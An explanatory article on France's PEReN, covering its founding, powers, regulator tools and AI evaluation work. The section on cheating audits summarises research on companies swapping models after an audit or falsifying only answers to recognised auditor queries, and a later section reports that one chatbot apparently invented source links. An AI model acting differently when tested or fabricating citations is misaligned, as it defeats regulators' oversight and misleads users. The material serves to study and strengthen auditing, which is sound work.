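# PEReN, France's digital regulation expertise centre, and its role in INESIA

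## What PEReN is, who runs it and why it was created

PEReN, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (roughly, "centre of expertise for digital regulation"), is a small team of data scientists and software developers inside the French state. It gives technical help to the public bodies that regulate online platforms by building tools for them, studying how platforms' algorithms behave and advising on draft rules. It has no regulatory powers of its own. The government created it on 31 August 2020. Since 2023 it has also tested AI models, and since January 2025 it has been one of the four members of INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security.

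### What regulators could not check

The engineers at a large platform know how its ranking or pricing algorithm works, but the officials who regulate the platform mostly do not, and they have to ask the company for much of the information they need. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Regulators have long dealt with it by designing incentives that lead firms to reveal what they know, or by using compulsory powers such as binding questionnaires, hearings and searches of premises.

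In PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021*, its director, Nicolas Deffieux, argued that regulators were too dependent on platforms' own accounts of themselves. Oversight at the time consisted mainly of reading platforms' transparency reports and sending them questions. Deffieux's concern was that a company can make mistakes in its answers and that, occasionally, one that knows it is being observed will hide something. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the cars behave differently during them. Because a check is weaker when the company expects it, Deffieux wanted regulators to be able to run tests unannounced and without the platform's help.

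The other half of the problem was a shortage of people on the public side who could judge a company's claim that a proposed rule was technically impossible. Deffieux accepted that companies may oppose a rule for commercial reasons, but he objected to their presenting those reasons as engineering constraints. He reported that public bodies had several times asked PEReN's staff to sit in on meetings with platforms' engineers to distinguish commercial objections from technical ones.

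The government described the situation in harsher terms in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendment No AC156* (2021), which it tabled that June to widen PEReN's powers. It wrote of opaque systems and of regulators' "heavy dependence on the goodwill" of the companies, and gave examples of what regulators wanted to find out. The CSA, then the broadcasting regulator, wanted an objective measure of how well social networks' moderation tools worked. Hadopi, then the anti-piracy authority, wanted to trace the advertising money behind sites that host copyrighted works without permission. A questionnaire to the companies concerned seems unlikely to settle either question.

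The government was asking for new powers and so had reason to exaggerate the problem, but it could cite difficulties from PEReN's first months. One platform, which the amendment does not name, had refused PEReN access to the programming interface that it offered to academic researchers, and platforms' terms of service forbade automated data collection. PEReN's engineers could not get the data, even data that anyone could see on a screen. Parliament addressed this problem in a law of October 2021, and later texts have adjusted the arrangement, most recently a decree of 27 August 2025 in the Journal officiel (2025).

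### The regulators it serves

France divides the regulation of digital services among several bodies. Arcom, which replaced the CSA and Hadopi in 2022, regulates broadcasting and online content. The CNIL enforces data-protection law, Arcep regulates telecoms and the post, and the Autorité de la concurrence polices cartels, mergers and abuses of market power. These four are independent authorities, so ministers cannot give them instructions. The DGCCRF, which handles consumer protection and fraud, is a directorate of the economy ministry and takes instructions from its minister. PEReN works for both kinds of body and for other ministry departments.

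The government argued for a single team, rather than separate data scientists at each regulator, because one platform can concern several regulators at once. A video service's recommendation algorithm can raise media, privacy and competition questions, and the amendment gives this overlap as the reason for PEReN's cross-sector design. PEReN also argues throughout its reports that such specialists are scarce and that a tool it has built for one authority can often serve another.

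Deffieux's favourite example in the report on 2021 was the Privacy Sandbox, Google's proposed replacement for the third-party cookies that advertisers use to track people across websites. PEReN set up a working group with the competition authority, the CNIL, Arcom and the economy and culture ministries. They examined the technology together, but each remained free to decide what it meant under its own law and to keep that view to itself.

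### The decree and the three ministers

Preparatory work began in 2018, as part of a wider government review of digital regulation. Decree No. 2020-1102 of 31 August 2020 then set PEReN up as a "service with national competence" (*service à compétence nationale*), a French administrative category for a unit that acts for the whole country but remains part of a ministry. PEReN is therefore neither a separate legal entity nor an independent authority. It cannot fine companies or decide whether they have broken the law. If its tests turn up something suspicious, the result is a lead for a regulator, which makes that decision.

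The ministers responsible for the economy, communication and digital affairs share authority over PEReN. "Communication" here means media policy, which belongs to the culture minister, so some documents list the culture minister instead. When PEReN delivered its first annual report in 2022, the three ministers were Bruno Le Maire, Rima Abdul Malak and Jean-Noël Barrot, according to the Ministère de la Culture. They influence PEReN mainly through its annual work programme, which the decree requires them to approve. PEReN draws up the programme after talks with the bodies it assists, weighing the effort each project needs against its value to whoever requested it.

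For staff and money, PEReN belongs to the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business. The DGE had 674 staff at its headquarters and 409 in the regions, according to its *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026). The organisation chart in that report places PEReN directly under the director general's office, next to the coordinator of the national AI strategy. Further down, in the department for the digital economy, the chart shows a separate unit with a similar name, the "Pôle Régulation des plateformes numériques". Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2026), an extract from the official business register, lists PEReN as still active on 20 January 2026, with offices at 120 rue de Bercy, in the ministry's quarter of Paris.

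The arrangement drew criticism within two days. In *For regulating or supervising, technical competence is required*, the jurist Marie-Anne Frison-Roche (2020) welcomed the pooling of technical skill but disagreed with where the government had placed it. The decree let only "State services" consult PEReN. Frison-Roche read this as excluding the independent regulators, which she thought needed the centre most, and the courts, which end up deciding many disputes about platforms. She asked who would benefit apart from the legislator and a few officials. She would have put the centre under the regulators' direction, so that both they and judges could consult it.

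Half of this objection no longer holds. The law of October 2021 expressly opened PEReN to independent authorities, and PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2022* records that every authority entitled to join had asked to. The amendment behind that law does not mention courts.

Her point about who should be in charge is harder to dismiss. An independent regulator that uses PEReN relies on staff paid by a directorate whose job is to help businesses grow, and on a work programme that ministers approve. Deffieux answered that PEReN has no regulatory powers and so cannot come into conflict with the regulators, which addresses the risk of rivalry but not the question of independence from ministers. The amendment does more to address her concern. It requires the agreement between PEReN and an authority to protect the authority's documents even within PEReN, and allows the agreement to place named PEReN staff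 under the authority's orders for the length of a job. These safeguards apply once PEReN has taken on a case, but the choice of cases still goes through the ministers.

### Staff and money

PEReN had seven staff at the end of 2020. A year later it had 16, or 15.5 full-time equivalents, even though people with the skills it needed were hard to find. It could have up to 20 posts in 2022, and it wanted to fill the remaining four with two image recognition specialists, a developer to build interfaces for users of its tools, and someone to run a network of experts across the public sector.

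PEReN reached its ceiling of 20 posts at the end of 2022. The ceiling rose to 25 for 2023, with the new posts meant for generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. PEReN hoped to fill them by autumn 2023. The latest published figure is still 25, which is the maximum number of posts rather than the number of staff.

The workload grew much faster than the team. PEReN counted 25 projects in 2021 and 70 in 2022, or three or four for every member of staff, though a "project" can be anything from a piece of advice to a working tool. Even in 2021, 14 of the 25 projects ran late or had to change in scale, although PEReN abandoned none of them. From 2022 it had to rank requests, giving preference to those that needed its most advanced skills or would produce something several bodies could use. It also learned to keep some capacity free for unplanned urgent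 requests.

PEReN spent 130,000 euros in 2021, the year it bought its own servers. Most of the money came from a ministerial modernisation fund and from France Relance, the recovery plan that followed the pandemic. PEReN cost the state more than this, because the figure excludes staff and premises, which the DGE paid for. The salaries of a dozen or more engineers and PhDs would come to several times that amount.

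The start-up money did not turn into a regular budget. According to PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023*, dated July 2024, the service has no budget line of its own, and the DGE covers its staff and running costs. The report on 2022 had said the same, and both contain a request, in almost the same words, for dedicated resources to guarantee PEReN's future. Without a budget line, PEReN depends on what the DGE can spare each year. It also competes with private employers for recruits, and in the report on 2023 it expressed some hope that a January 2024 government circular on pay for digital specialists would help.

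PEReN does not subcontract, because it wants to keep the knowledge inside the state. It uses only open-source software and buys refurbished machines where performance is not critical. Its staff share graphics cards, the processors that AI work depends on, by splitting each card's memory among several users. PEReN sized its equipment to meet 90 percent of the team's constant needs and uses public facilities such as the Jean Zay supercomputer for the rest.

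### Nicolas Deffieux

Deffieux worked for regulators before he came to PEReN. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Nicolas Deffieux est nommé rapporteur général adjoint* (2012), he trained at the business school ESSEC and at ENSPTT, the graduate school of the old posts and telecoms administration, and joined the telecoms regulator, now Arcep, in 2001. He first worked there on the pricing of unbundling, which is what the former monopoly could charge rivals to use its telephone lines. That work is good training in dealing with information gaps, because the regulator needs cost figures that the network's owner holds. He moved on to network economics, took charge of the unit for economic and competition analysis in 2005 and became director of economic affairs and forward planning in 2009. On 1 October 2012 the competition authority made him a deputy general rapporteur, one of the officials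 who lead its investigations, and put him in charge of one of its antitrust units.

PEReN now assists both of these authorities, and Deffieux's view of its purpose reflects his experience on the regulators' side. He called it a way to correct the public authorities' "technical deficit" relative to the large platforms, and also a tool of sovereignty, because the state keeps the skills and the code. In the report on 2022, he said PEReN was distinctive because the same team can both analyse systems and build them. He added that the European Commission had chosen a similar model for its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which gives the Commission technical support in enforcing EU platform law.

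He also pressed early for PEReN's remit to include artificial intelligence. In the report on 2021, published before ChatGPT was released, he argued that platforms depend heavily on AI and that many different regulators would soon need the same expertise. Two years later PEReN had begun its first substantial work on generative models. Deffieux specified that the tools were meant to help regulators and ministries analyse such systems and understand their limits, and that PEReN's role was not to deploy them.

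Deffieux signed all three annual reports, for 2021, 2022 and 2023, as director. The 2023 report, from July 2024, is the latest confirmation that he held the post. In 2023, PEReN created lead roles below the director for research and ethics, data science, and software engineering. It advertised the research and ethics role in December 2024 under the title *Directeur (trice) de Projets*, and asked for a doctorate and postdoctoral research experience. The person hired would coordinate PEReN's public research and help to frame its studies of possible discrimination by algorithms.

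## How PEReN works for regulators: requests, legal powers and tools

PEReN plans its work a year at a time. It first asks its partners, the regulators and ministry departments it assists, what they need. Then it brings them together to discuss which projects should come first; it held two such meetings in 2022. According to PEReN's report on 2023, the choice depends on a project's value, the effort it requires, how difficult it is, whether the partner's legal framework allows it, and whether other bodies or the public could use the result. The three ministers then approve the programme.

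### From request to result

An independent regulator also needs an agreement with PEReN that sets out how PEReN will handle its documents. According to PEReN's report for 2021, it signed seven agreements with partners that year, which took an average of 120 days each. Some of these arrangements support live investigations. In 2021, PEReN gave the competition authority software and computing time for its inquiries, and the authority appointed a member of PEReN's staff as an outside rapporteur to work on them.

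A request can take years to complete. Hadopi requested a project on the advertising money behind piracy sites for the 2021 programme. In 2022 PEReN supplied components for analysing the services that such sites use, including advertising networks, audience trackers and payment systems. In 2023 it collected public data from a set of sites identified by Arcom, Hadopi's successor. It sorted the requests that a browser sends and receives during a visit to find those connected with advertising or tracking, and mapped the companies that did most to fund and run the sites. Arcom used the results in its work on voluntary agreements, which French intellectual property law allows it to encourage with certain online service providers. PEReN did not rule on whether any of the companies had done anything wrong.

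The same division of labour applies to a tool that PEReN built for ARPE, the authority for relations between work platforms and their drivers and couriers. ARPE needed a list of the platforms it covers, but the companies register under such varied activity codes that the business register was little help. PEReN's tool searches public information about mobile apps, using AI and rules of thumb based on knowledge of the sector, and discards most of the irrelevant ones. Lawyers then check the remaining apps, because PEReN does not think software should make the legal classification. ARPE used the tool to prepare the electoral rolls for the May 2024 vote, in which drivers and couriers chose the organisations that represent them.

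PEReN tries to build such tools from reusable parts. It runs shared programming interfaces that collect web pages, classify text or group documents, and partners can use them without their own servers or specialists. A partner must show that it has the legal authority to collect web pages before using the interfaces to do so.

PEReN's projects rose from 25 in 2021 to 70 in 2022, according to the key figures in its report on 2022, although the text of the same report gives about sixty. The total for 2023 was again about 70. The reports on 2022 and 2023 each list only about 50 projects. Some of the others may have been too small to describe, but all three annual reports also state that PEReN omits certain confidential projects or describes them only loosely. A regulator could therefore be using PEReN's help in an investigation without any public record of it, and the published lists are a poor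 guide to which regulators use PEReN most.

### The power to experiment

Parliament passed Article 36 of the law of 25 October 2021 in response to the platforms that had refused to cooperate. The article opened PEReN to independent authorities, allowed it to do public research, and created what the French texts call an experimentation power, the right to collect publicly accessible data from platforms to build and test prototype tools. The law let the government choose which state service would hold this power, and the government chose PEReN by decree in April 2022.

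Under the original wording, platforms could not refuse PEReN access to programming interfaces they offered to others, limit how much data it extracted from public databases, or rely on terms of service that banned automated collection. The government's amendment in the Assemblée nationale also counted data as public even when a visitor needed an account to see it.

PEReN must notify the platform before it starts collecting data. The collection must be proportionate and strictly necessary for the experiment, and PEReN may not use facial recognition on the content. It must destroy the data when the work ends, and in any case within nine months.

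PEReN can give regulators a finished tool but none of the data it collected while building it, as it explained in its report on 2022. This is the most important limit for regulators, who must run the tool themselves, under their own legal powers, if they want evidence. Without this rule, PEReN could gather evidence for a regulator that had no right to collect it by calling the work an experiment.

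PEReN launched its first five experiments in the summer of 2022 and reported on them to Parliament and the CNIL in May 2023. The results were mixed. One experiment showed that public information was enough to track prices and delivery times on online marketplaces. In another, PEReN created fictitious users, each with a browsing history stored in cookies, to see how platforms personalise their results. The profiles worked, but so much of the code depended on the platform under study that PEReN gave up on a universal tool.

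In a third experiment, PEReN looked for filter bubbles, in which a platform recommends more and more of the same kind of content. It simulated users on a video platform and tried to identify the subject of each video from its written description, without storing or analysing the video itself. This kept data collection to a minimum, but the method failed because people write descriptions to help others find a video, and often do not summarise what is in it. PEReN continued the work in 2023 as a research project that analysed the videos directly.

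The experiment with the widest potential use was a black-box test of pricing algorithms, which involves sending inputs to a system and studying its outputs without access to its code. PEReN and a team at Inria, the national computer science institute, had already tried the method on artificial data in 2021. The tester selects the inputs, for example by varying one detail of an order at a time, and uses statistics to work out which factors affect the price and how. In the 2022 experiment, PEReN automated the choice of each new batch of inputs to learn more from fewer requests. An EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, and a test of this kind could be used to check those disclosures against the algorithm's behaviour. The test would not explain the whole algorithm, and PEReN does not claim that it would.

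The last of the five dealt with route-planning apps for drivers. A 2021 climate law put new obligations on them, including some on how they use main and secondary roads. PEReN collected the suggested routes and matched them to maps of the road network, but it had too little data to get far with testing compliance. It returned to the subject in 2023 with a prototype that checked routes on mobile apps. Its other experiment that year was on commercial language models.

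### What changed in 2024

Four articles of a law of 21 May 2024, known by its French initials as the SREN law, concern PEReN. Article 62 widened the range of companies PEReN can study. The old definition covered platforms that rank other people's content or bring buyers and sellers together. The new one adds all the "core platform services" in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which include cloud computing, browsers, operating systems and virtual assistants. It also covers any professional online service that uses algorithms to process content, goods or services for the public.

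Article 42 extended the experimentation power to providers of AI systems. It also allows PEReN's own research to help detect and understand "systemic risks", the EU's term for the wider harms that very large platforms may cause. PEReN may use automated collection for this research too, and keep the data for up to five years, so it can follow an algorithm over several years, which the nine-month limit on experiments rules out.

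The 2024 law seems to have weakened PEReN's position in one respect, by removing the sentence that forbade platforms to refuse PEReN. France told Brussels in April 2025 that Parliament had removed it because it could be read as placing obligations on platforms (European Commission, *Entwurf eines Dekrets zur Änderung des Dekrets Nr. 2022-603*, 2025, in German). The new text lets PEReN collect public data whatever a platform's terms of use or licences say. Platforms have six weeks to comment on the security of their service, how to use their programming interface and any flaws or bias they know of in the data. They do not have to reply, but PEReN must take into account any comments they send.

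PEReN can therefore still collect what is visible on a public page, even if the company objects. But if a platform refused access to its programming interface, as one did before the 2021 law, PEReN could apparently no longer rely on article 36. In its report on 2022, PEReN wrote that platforms had a duty to cooperate with experiments, but that description now looks out of date.

The detailed rules came 15 months after the law, in JORF's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025), which was published in France's official journal and took effect on 30 August 2025. It applies the 2022 decree's rules on collection to research as well as experiments, and replaces references to "online platforms" with the broader "digital services".

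### Measuring a cookie banner

PEReN's best-documented work for a regulator is a tool for the CNIL that examines cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. Some banners use dark patterns, design features that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. A common example is a large, bright "accept" button next to a refusal option in small grey type.

The project began in 2022 in a working group that PEReN ran with the CNIL, Arcom, the competition authority and the economy and culture ministries. The members had no common definition at first. Consumer, competition and data-protection law approach the subject differently, and researchers have their own definitions. The group drew up a shared classification, and PEReN built a prototype that could measure a few visible properties of an interface, such as the size and contrast of its buttons. That year, PEReN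 also built a tool for the CNIL that lists the cookies stored in a browser before and after someone responds to a banner.

In 2023 the CNIL asked PEReN to adapt the prototype to measure consent banners objectively and on a large scale. The new version regularly repeats its measurements across sites chosen to represent the French web, so the CNIL can see current practice and whether it changes. The tool can also simulate a visitor's path through a site, for example by accepting cookies on one visit and refusing them on another, and compare how the site looks and performs. PEReN describes the number of sites as very large but gives no figure, and it publishes no error rate.

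This is a considerable gain for an authority that would otherwise have to look at banners one at a time. But the measurements do not settle the legal question. Finding that one button is twice the size of another does not show how many people were misled or whether the difference makes their consent invalid. PEReN's own definition of dark patterns also refers to features *meant* to influence users, and a browser cannot measure intent. The CNIL would have to judge each case under data-protection law and hear the company's side before it could penalise anyone. The tool is probably most useful earlier, when the CNIL is deciding which sites to examine more closely.

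### One technical account for several regulators

Google's Privacy Sandbox posed a different problem, because several regulators needed to understand the same complicated proposal. In 2019 Google announced that Chrome, the world's most widely used browser, would drop third-party cookies by 2023. A change that protects users' privacy may also strengthen Google's hold on advertising, so the CNIL and the competition authority could reasonably reach different conclusions about the proposal.

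PEReN's working group therefore shared only the technical analysis. A competition authority that might have a case open would probably take part only if it could keep its legal view to itself. PEReN published a version of the analysis for the general public in April 2022 and an update in May 2024. It also ran a group in which public bodies compared how they collect web data and discussed possible changes to the law.

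Article 51 of the SREN law created a permanent network for this sort of coordination. Its members include Arcom, the CNIL, Arcep, the competition authority, ARPE and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The network can ask PEReN to analyse any question within its remit. PEReN led the Privacy Sandbox group, but the ministers for digital affairs and culture take turns chairing this network, and the digital ministry provides its secretariat.

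### Work for Brussels and on the AI Act

In 2023 PEReN and the European Commission signed a cooperation agreement on two EU laws, which they renewed in 2024. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Digital Markets Act restricts the conduct of the most powerful platforms, called gatekeepers. PEReN treated supporting the Commission on these laws as a priority for 2024, but described the agreement only as an exchange of practices and expertise. In its reports, PEReN does not name any Commission investigation that used its work.

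In February 2024, PEReN and the European Commission held a hackathon in Brussels to produce free tools for studying platforms' algorithms. Article 44 of the SREN law also gives PEReN a role in building the EU's expertise on systemic risks.

In France, PEReN has helped put both laws into practice. In October 2023 it held a workshop with Arcom to ask researchers what data they would need from platforms under the Digital Services Act. It also wrote a protocol for the DGE on detecting whether a gatekeeper has broken the rules against combining personal data across its services.

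From 2021 to 2023, while governments were negotiating the EU AI Act, PEReN gave technical advice to the officials preparing France's position. In 2022, it analysed the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, as well as general-purpose AI, including large language models.

None of the four SREN articles gives PEReN a specific task under the AI Act. It may collect data from AI providers for experiments and research, but not to check compliance. The French authorities that enforce the Act could still ask PEReN for technical help, as other regulators do, but they would make any decision about a breach themselves.

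### Independence from the ministry

The SREN law partly addressed Frison-Roche's objection to ministerial control, raised in PEReN's first days. Article 44 allows Arcom, which oversees the Digital Services Act in France as the national digital services coordinator, to call on PEReN under an agreement, for instance to audit an algorithm. PEReN does this work "en toute indépendance" (in full independence).

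The guarantee is useful, but it covers only PEReN's help to the coordinator. When PEReN works for the CNIL or the competition authority, protection depends on the individual agreements. The guarantee also does not change who pays PEReN or who approves its programme.

The DGE also requests work from PEReN. In 2022 its economists asked PEReN to find out which sellers the big online marketplaces displayed most prominently. PEReN collected product listings in France, Germany and Italy and used the sellers' addresses to estimate where they came from. The DGE wanted to use the results in policies to help French businesses sell online. The request was not improper, but it served industrial policy and took time from a team of about 20 people in a year when PEReN had begun to ration its help.

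It is harder to see how the DGE's role would distort a finding. The regulator frames the question, can run the tool itself and draws its own conclusion, and PEReN publishes the code of some of its tools so that anyone can inspect it. PEReN also has no regulatory powers, so a minister who put pressure on it could not directly change a regulator's decision. The CNIL, Arcom and the competition authority all use PEReN, so it is too strong to say that such a service cannot help independent authorities.

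Ministers have more influence over which questions PEReN takes up, and when. A regulator whose project loses priority may have no other team to turn to. None of the three annual reports mentions a minister removing a regulator's project, but PEReN writes those reports and answers to those ministers, so it would be unlikely to include such a complaint. A better test would be a regulator's request to examine a company that the economy ministry was trying to attract to France, but the reports contain no such case.

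## How PEReN evaluates AI models and detects artificial content

PEReN began testing commercial large language models in 2023, under the experimentation power it had already used to study marketplaces and video platforms. To find a sound method for evaluating the models from the outside, it tried metrics and test datasets that researchers had published. According to PEReN's report on 2023, some of these suited an audit much better than others. PEReN concluded that black-box audits of language models need their own methods, datasets and metrics, particularly when the model is part of a larger product.

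The activity report gives no scores and does not name the models, so the finding concerns the tests and cannot be used to rank companies' chatbots.

PEReN does not explain in detail why the published tests fell short, but some likely reasons are well known. Researchers design many tests for people who run the model themselves. Some metrics require the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which a commercial service may not disclose. A finished chatbot also adds hidden instructions, filters and often a search engine, and the company can change any of them without notice. If the chatbot gives a bad answer, an outsider can't easily tell which part caused it. A regulator may not always need to know, since users receive the whole product's answers, but a test designed for the model alone can be misleading about the product.

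PEReN also evaluated open-source language models that year as part of building a detector of hate speech in French, a language with few labelled examples to train on. It also published a software library for testing models that handle text and images together.

### What a sample of answers can prove

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a lender's model approves applicants under 30. It cannot see the code, but it can submit applications and count the approvals. If it picks the applications at random from that group, a statistical result called Hoeffding's bound gives a number of queries that is sure to be enough:

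n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error, and δ is the risk of missing the true figure by more than that margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, both are 0.05, and n is 738. If the model approves 60% of those applications, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate for the whole group, whatever its size, lies between 55% and 65%.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 2,952 queries, four times as many, because the formula squares the margin. The regulator also needs more queries to compare two groups, with 1,476 in each group to measure the difference between their approval rates to within 5 points.

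With a chatbot, the regulator must also decide what counts as a favourable answer and which questions represent ordinary use, and the formula does not help with either decision.

It also assumes that the system treats the regulator as it treats everyone else. A company that recognises the test queries can answer them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A larger sample then only measures the false answers more precisely. PEReN faces this risk because it must notify a platform before starting an experiment. In its 2023 test of route-planning apps, it made its requests look as much like an ordinary user's as possible. Its stated aim was to avoid disturbing the service, but this should also have made the requests harder to single out.

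### When a company tries to cheat the audit

Two academic papers with contributors from PEReN examine how well an auditor can protect itself. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that changes its model after the audit. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses, such as a decision tree, and which group every possible applicant belongs to. It measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company may then switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could discover a changed answer by repeating a query.

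The auditor therefore wants to choose queries that leave the company as little freedom as possible. Godinot and colleagues measure this freedom by taking all the models that fit the answers given and finding the largest difference in demographic parity between any two of them. Since demographic parity runs from −1 to 1, the difference can be at most 2. Their main theorem covers a company whose type of model can reproduce any pattern of decisions at all. In that case, the remaining freedom is:

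2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried)

An auditor who queries 10% of each group still leaves the company 1.8 out of 2. The formula depends only on how much of each group the auditor queries, so no method of choosing individual queries can beat choosing them at random. One answer from a model that can fit anything reveals nothing about its other decisions. The paper extends the result to models that can match any audit set of reasonable size while making few errors elsewhere, which researchers have found large models can often do.

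All of this is consistent with the figure of 738 queries, because that sample describes the model that answered them, while the theorem is about the model the company might install the next day.

The experiments used records of 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and 22,268 adults whose incomes were known. Godinot and colleagues tried four families of fairly simple models with 500 combinations of settings, and audited 10% of each dataset. Models that could fit more patterns left the company more freedom, which came close to the maximum of 2 on the student and income data. Choosing the version that was hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%, except for decision trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

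On the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best were relatively easy to audit, so an honest company would probably not make an audit difficult by accident, though a dishonest one could easily do so on purpose. The paper concludes that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require certificates, which are proofs that a company produces and a regulator can check with little effort. The theorem assumes a single audit, though. A regulator that returned later with new random queries might notice the change, which supports Deffieux's case for unannounced tests.

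*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) addresses a harder case, in which the company recognises the auditor's queries and falsifies only those answers. The auditor defends against this by knowing something about the correct answers in advance, for example by collecting posts that any fair moderation system should allow. A company that alters its decisions to look fair will tend to make more errors on such cases, and the auditor treats the answers as manipulated if the error rate is above a certain level.

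This defence fails if the company knows which models the auditor will accept as plausible. At least one of those models must be fair, since otherwise the auditor could find the company unfair without an audit, and the company can give that model's answers. Public test datasets are therefore a weak protection against cheating, and PEReN found other problems with them in 2023.

When the auditor keeps its data secret, its chance of catching the company depends on the number of queries and on how far the data are from showing equal outcomes for the two groups, relative to the error the auditor tolerates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the chance is zero if the data show equal outcomes. If the distance from equal outcomes equals the tolerated error, the auditor always detects the manipulation. The result assumes that the auditor considers every plausible model equally likely.

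They then simulated audits with employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. To falsify the answers, they used four standard methods that developers normally use to make models fairer. The simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was almost all of the unfairness in their models. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 prevented this in only one of the four cases, which was recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, honest models also make more errors, so a dishonest company can pass off false answers as ordinary errors.

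Knowing the type of model therefore improves an auditor's guarantee only if that type can't fit everything, and knowing the correct answers helps most if they are secret and the task is easy. Both papers deal with yes-or-no decisions rather than language models. Auditing a chatbot with open-ended questions looks difficult using either kind of knowledge, because language models are very flexible and many questions have no single correct answer.

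These papers are academic research and do not set out an official PEReN method. The first paper has five authors, two of whom, Camilla Penzo and Augustin Godinot, list PEReN as an affiliation. Godinot also lists the University of Rennes, Inria and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The second paper has eight authors, and Godinot, one of its two joint lead authors, is the only one to list PEReN.

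PEReN joined the national register of research bodies in June 2022. It also took on a doctoral student that year with Inria, the CNRS and the University of Rennes, according to its report on 2022. PEReN does not name the student, but the institutions match Godinot's. PEReN planned to host another doctoral student from autumn 2024, whose thesis on auditing large language models would continue the 2023 experiment.

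### Detecting generated faces

In 2022 VIGINUM, the state service that protects France against foreign digital interference, asked PEReN for a way to spot artificial profile photos on fake accounts. VIGINUM is part of the SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. At the time, the most realistic fake faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images while the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve until the first can produce convincing faces.

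PEReN's tool estimates the probability that a GAN produced a given face. It can run several detection models, which PEReN took from academic research and retrained for different uses. The most accurate need a lot of computing power, while a simpler one can process a large stream of images but makes more mistakes. The tool can also try to identify which kind of GAN produced a photo, which may help link fake accounts from the same network. This is harder, and PEReN reports that it reduces performance.

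PEReN's report gives no error rates, but even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly real photos when few are artificial. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 profile photos are artificial, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 950 artificial photos and 4,950 real ones, so only about one in six flagged photos will be artificial. VIGINUM could run a fast detector first and then a slower, more accurate one on the flagged photos, although PEReN does not describe how VIGINUM uses the tool. Even a correctly flagged photo is only a clue to foreign interference, because people also create fake accounts to harvest personal data or make someone look more popular.

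Diffusion models, which can create an image from a written description, became widely popular in late 2022, and PEReN expected them to replace GANs. Detectors often rely on small traces that one kind of generator leaves in its images, so they can fail on images from another. PEReN studied whether its detection methods would also work on images from diffusion models, but its report on 2023 does not give the result.

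People can also try to fool a detector. In 2022, during negotiations on a proposed EU regulation against child sexual abuse, PEReN built demonstrations to show French officials how someone could evade or misuse the algorithms that recognise abuse material. PEReN thought the work could also apply to other AI models that recognise or classify content.

### Checking chatbots' sources for Arcep

Unlike the 2023 experiment, a later study called IMPACTIA has published figures. PEReN carried it out with Arcep, the telecoms regulator, between February and September 2025, and Arcep's *IA générative* (2026) reports the results. Arcep wanted to know how chatbots affect the open internet, meaning people's freedom to find and share the content and services they choose. PEReN examined how Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity use the web to answer questions, and whether the sources they cite support their answers.

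The study used 800 questions, divided equally between politics, science, history and general subjects. PEReN put each question to each service 20 times, ten times as written and ten times with a request for sources. This produced 16,000 answers per service and about 200,000 citations in all. PEReN checked whether each link worked and retrieved the page. Another language model then scored the page's support for the answer as 0 (none), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). Each answer's score was the average across its sources, and people checked a sample of the model's scores by hand.

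Arcep labels the services A, B and C, so readers can't match the results to the companies. Services A and C almost always cited sources, while B did so only on request. The services typically gave three to seven sources per answer. More than 90% of the links worked in most tests, but fewer than 90% did for political questions. Service B gave many links to missing or restricted pages, especially when asked for sources. Arcep suggests that B may have invented some of the addresses.

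The sources usually supported the answers. In every test, at least half of the answers got the full score of 1 and three quarters scored 0.75 or more, though results were weaker for politics. The score measures whether the sources support an answer, not whether it is true, so an answer that repeats a mistake from its source still scores 1.

The citations were also highly concentrated. Of the 9,206 websites the services cited, 185 (2%) received about 49% of the citations, while 72% received no more than ten each. All three services cited Wikipedia most, and homework-help sites also appeared often. Some concentration is reasonable, since good information is not spread evenly across the web. PEReN also put the questions to Google Search but did not analyse the diversity of search engines' results in the same way, so Arcep could not say whether chatbots offer a narrower or wider range of sources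 than search engines.

The study's method limits what its figures can prove. PEReN used the services' programming interfaces rather than the apps that most people use, and Arcep accepts that the study did not fully reproduce ordinary conditions. The 16,000 answers per service come from 800 questions, which were not a random sample of what people ask. Repeating the questions shows how much the answers vary, but doesn't make the questions more representative. Some websites block automated visitors, so a link that failed PEReN's check might still open in a browser. The results describe three services as they were in 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

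As in its other work for regulators, PEReN supplied the technical analysis and left the policy to Arcep. Arcep made six groups of recommendations, one of which aims to make AI services more transparent and easier to evaluate. That group includes better monitoring of models' performance and, where appropriate, support for smaller models.

### Computing power and access

Smaller models would also suit PEReN's own servers, which cover most of its computing needs. PEReN prefers to make its code more efficient rather than buy more graphics cards, and it lends computing capacity to other public bodies with modest or occasional needs.

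This should be enough for studies like IMPACTIA, because the companies' own computers run the models and PEReN mainly has to send the questions, store the answers and check the sources. PEReN would probably need more hardware to run a very large model itself. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to hold its parameters, which takes at least 13 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. PEReN's report on 2023 does not give the number of its cards, but a team that splits each card among several users is unlikely to have 13 to spare.

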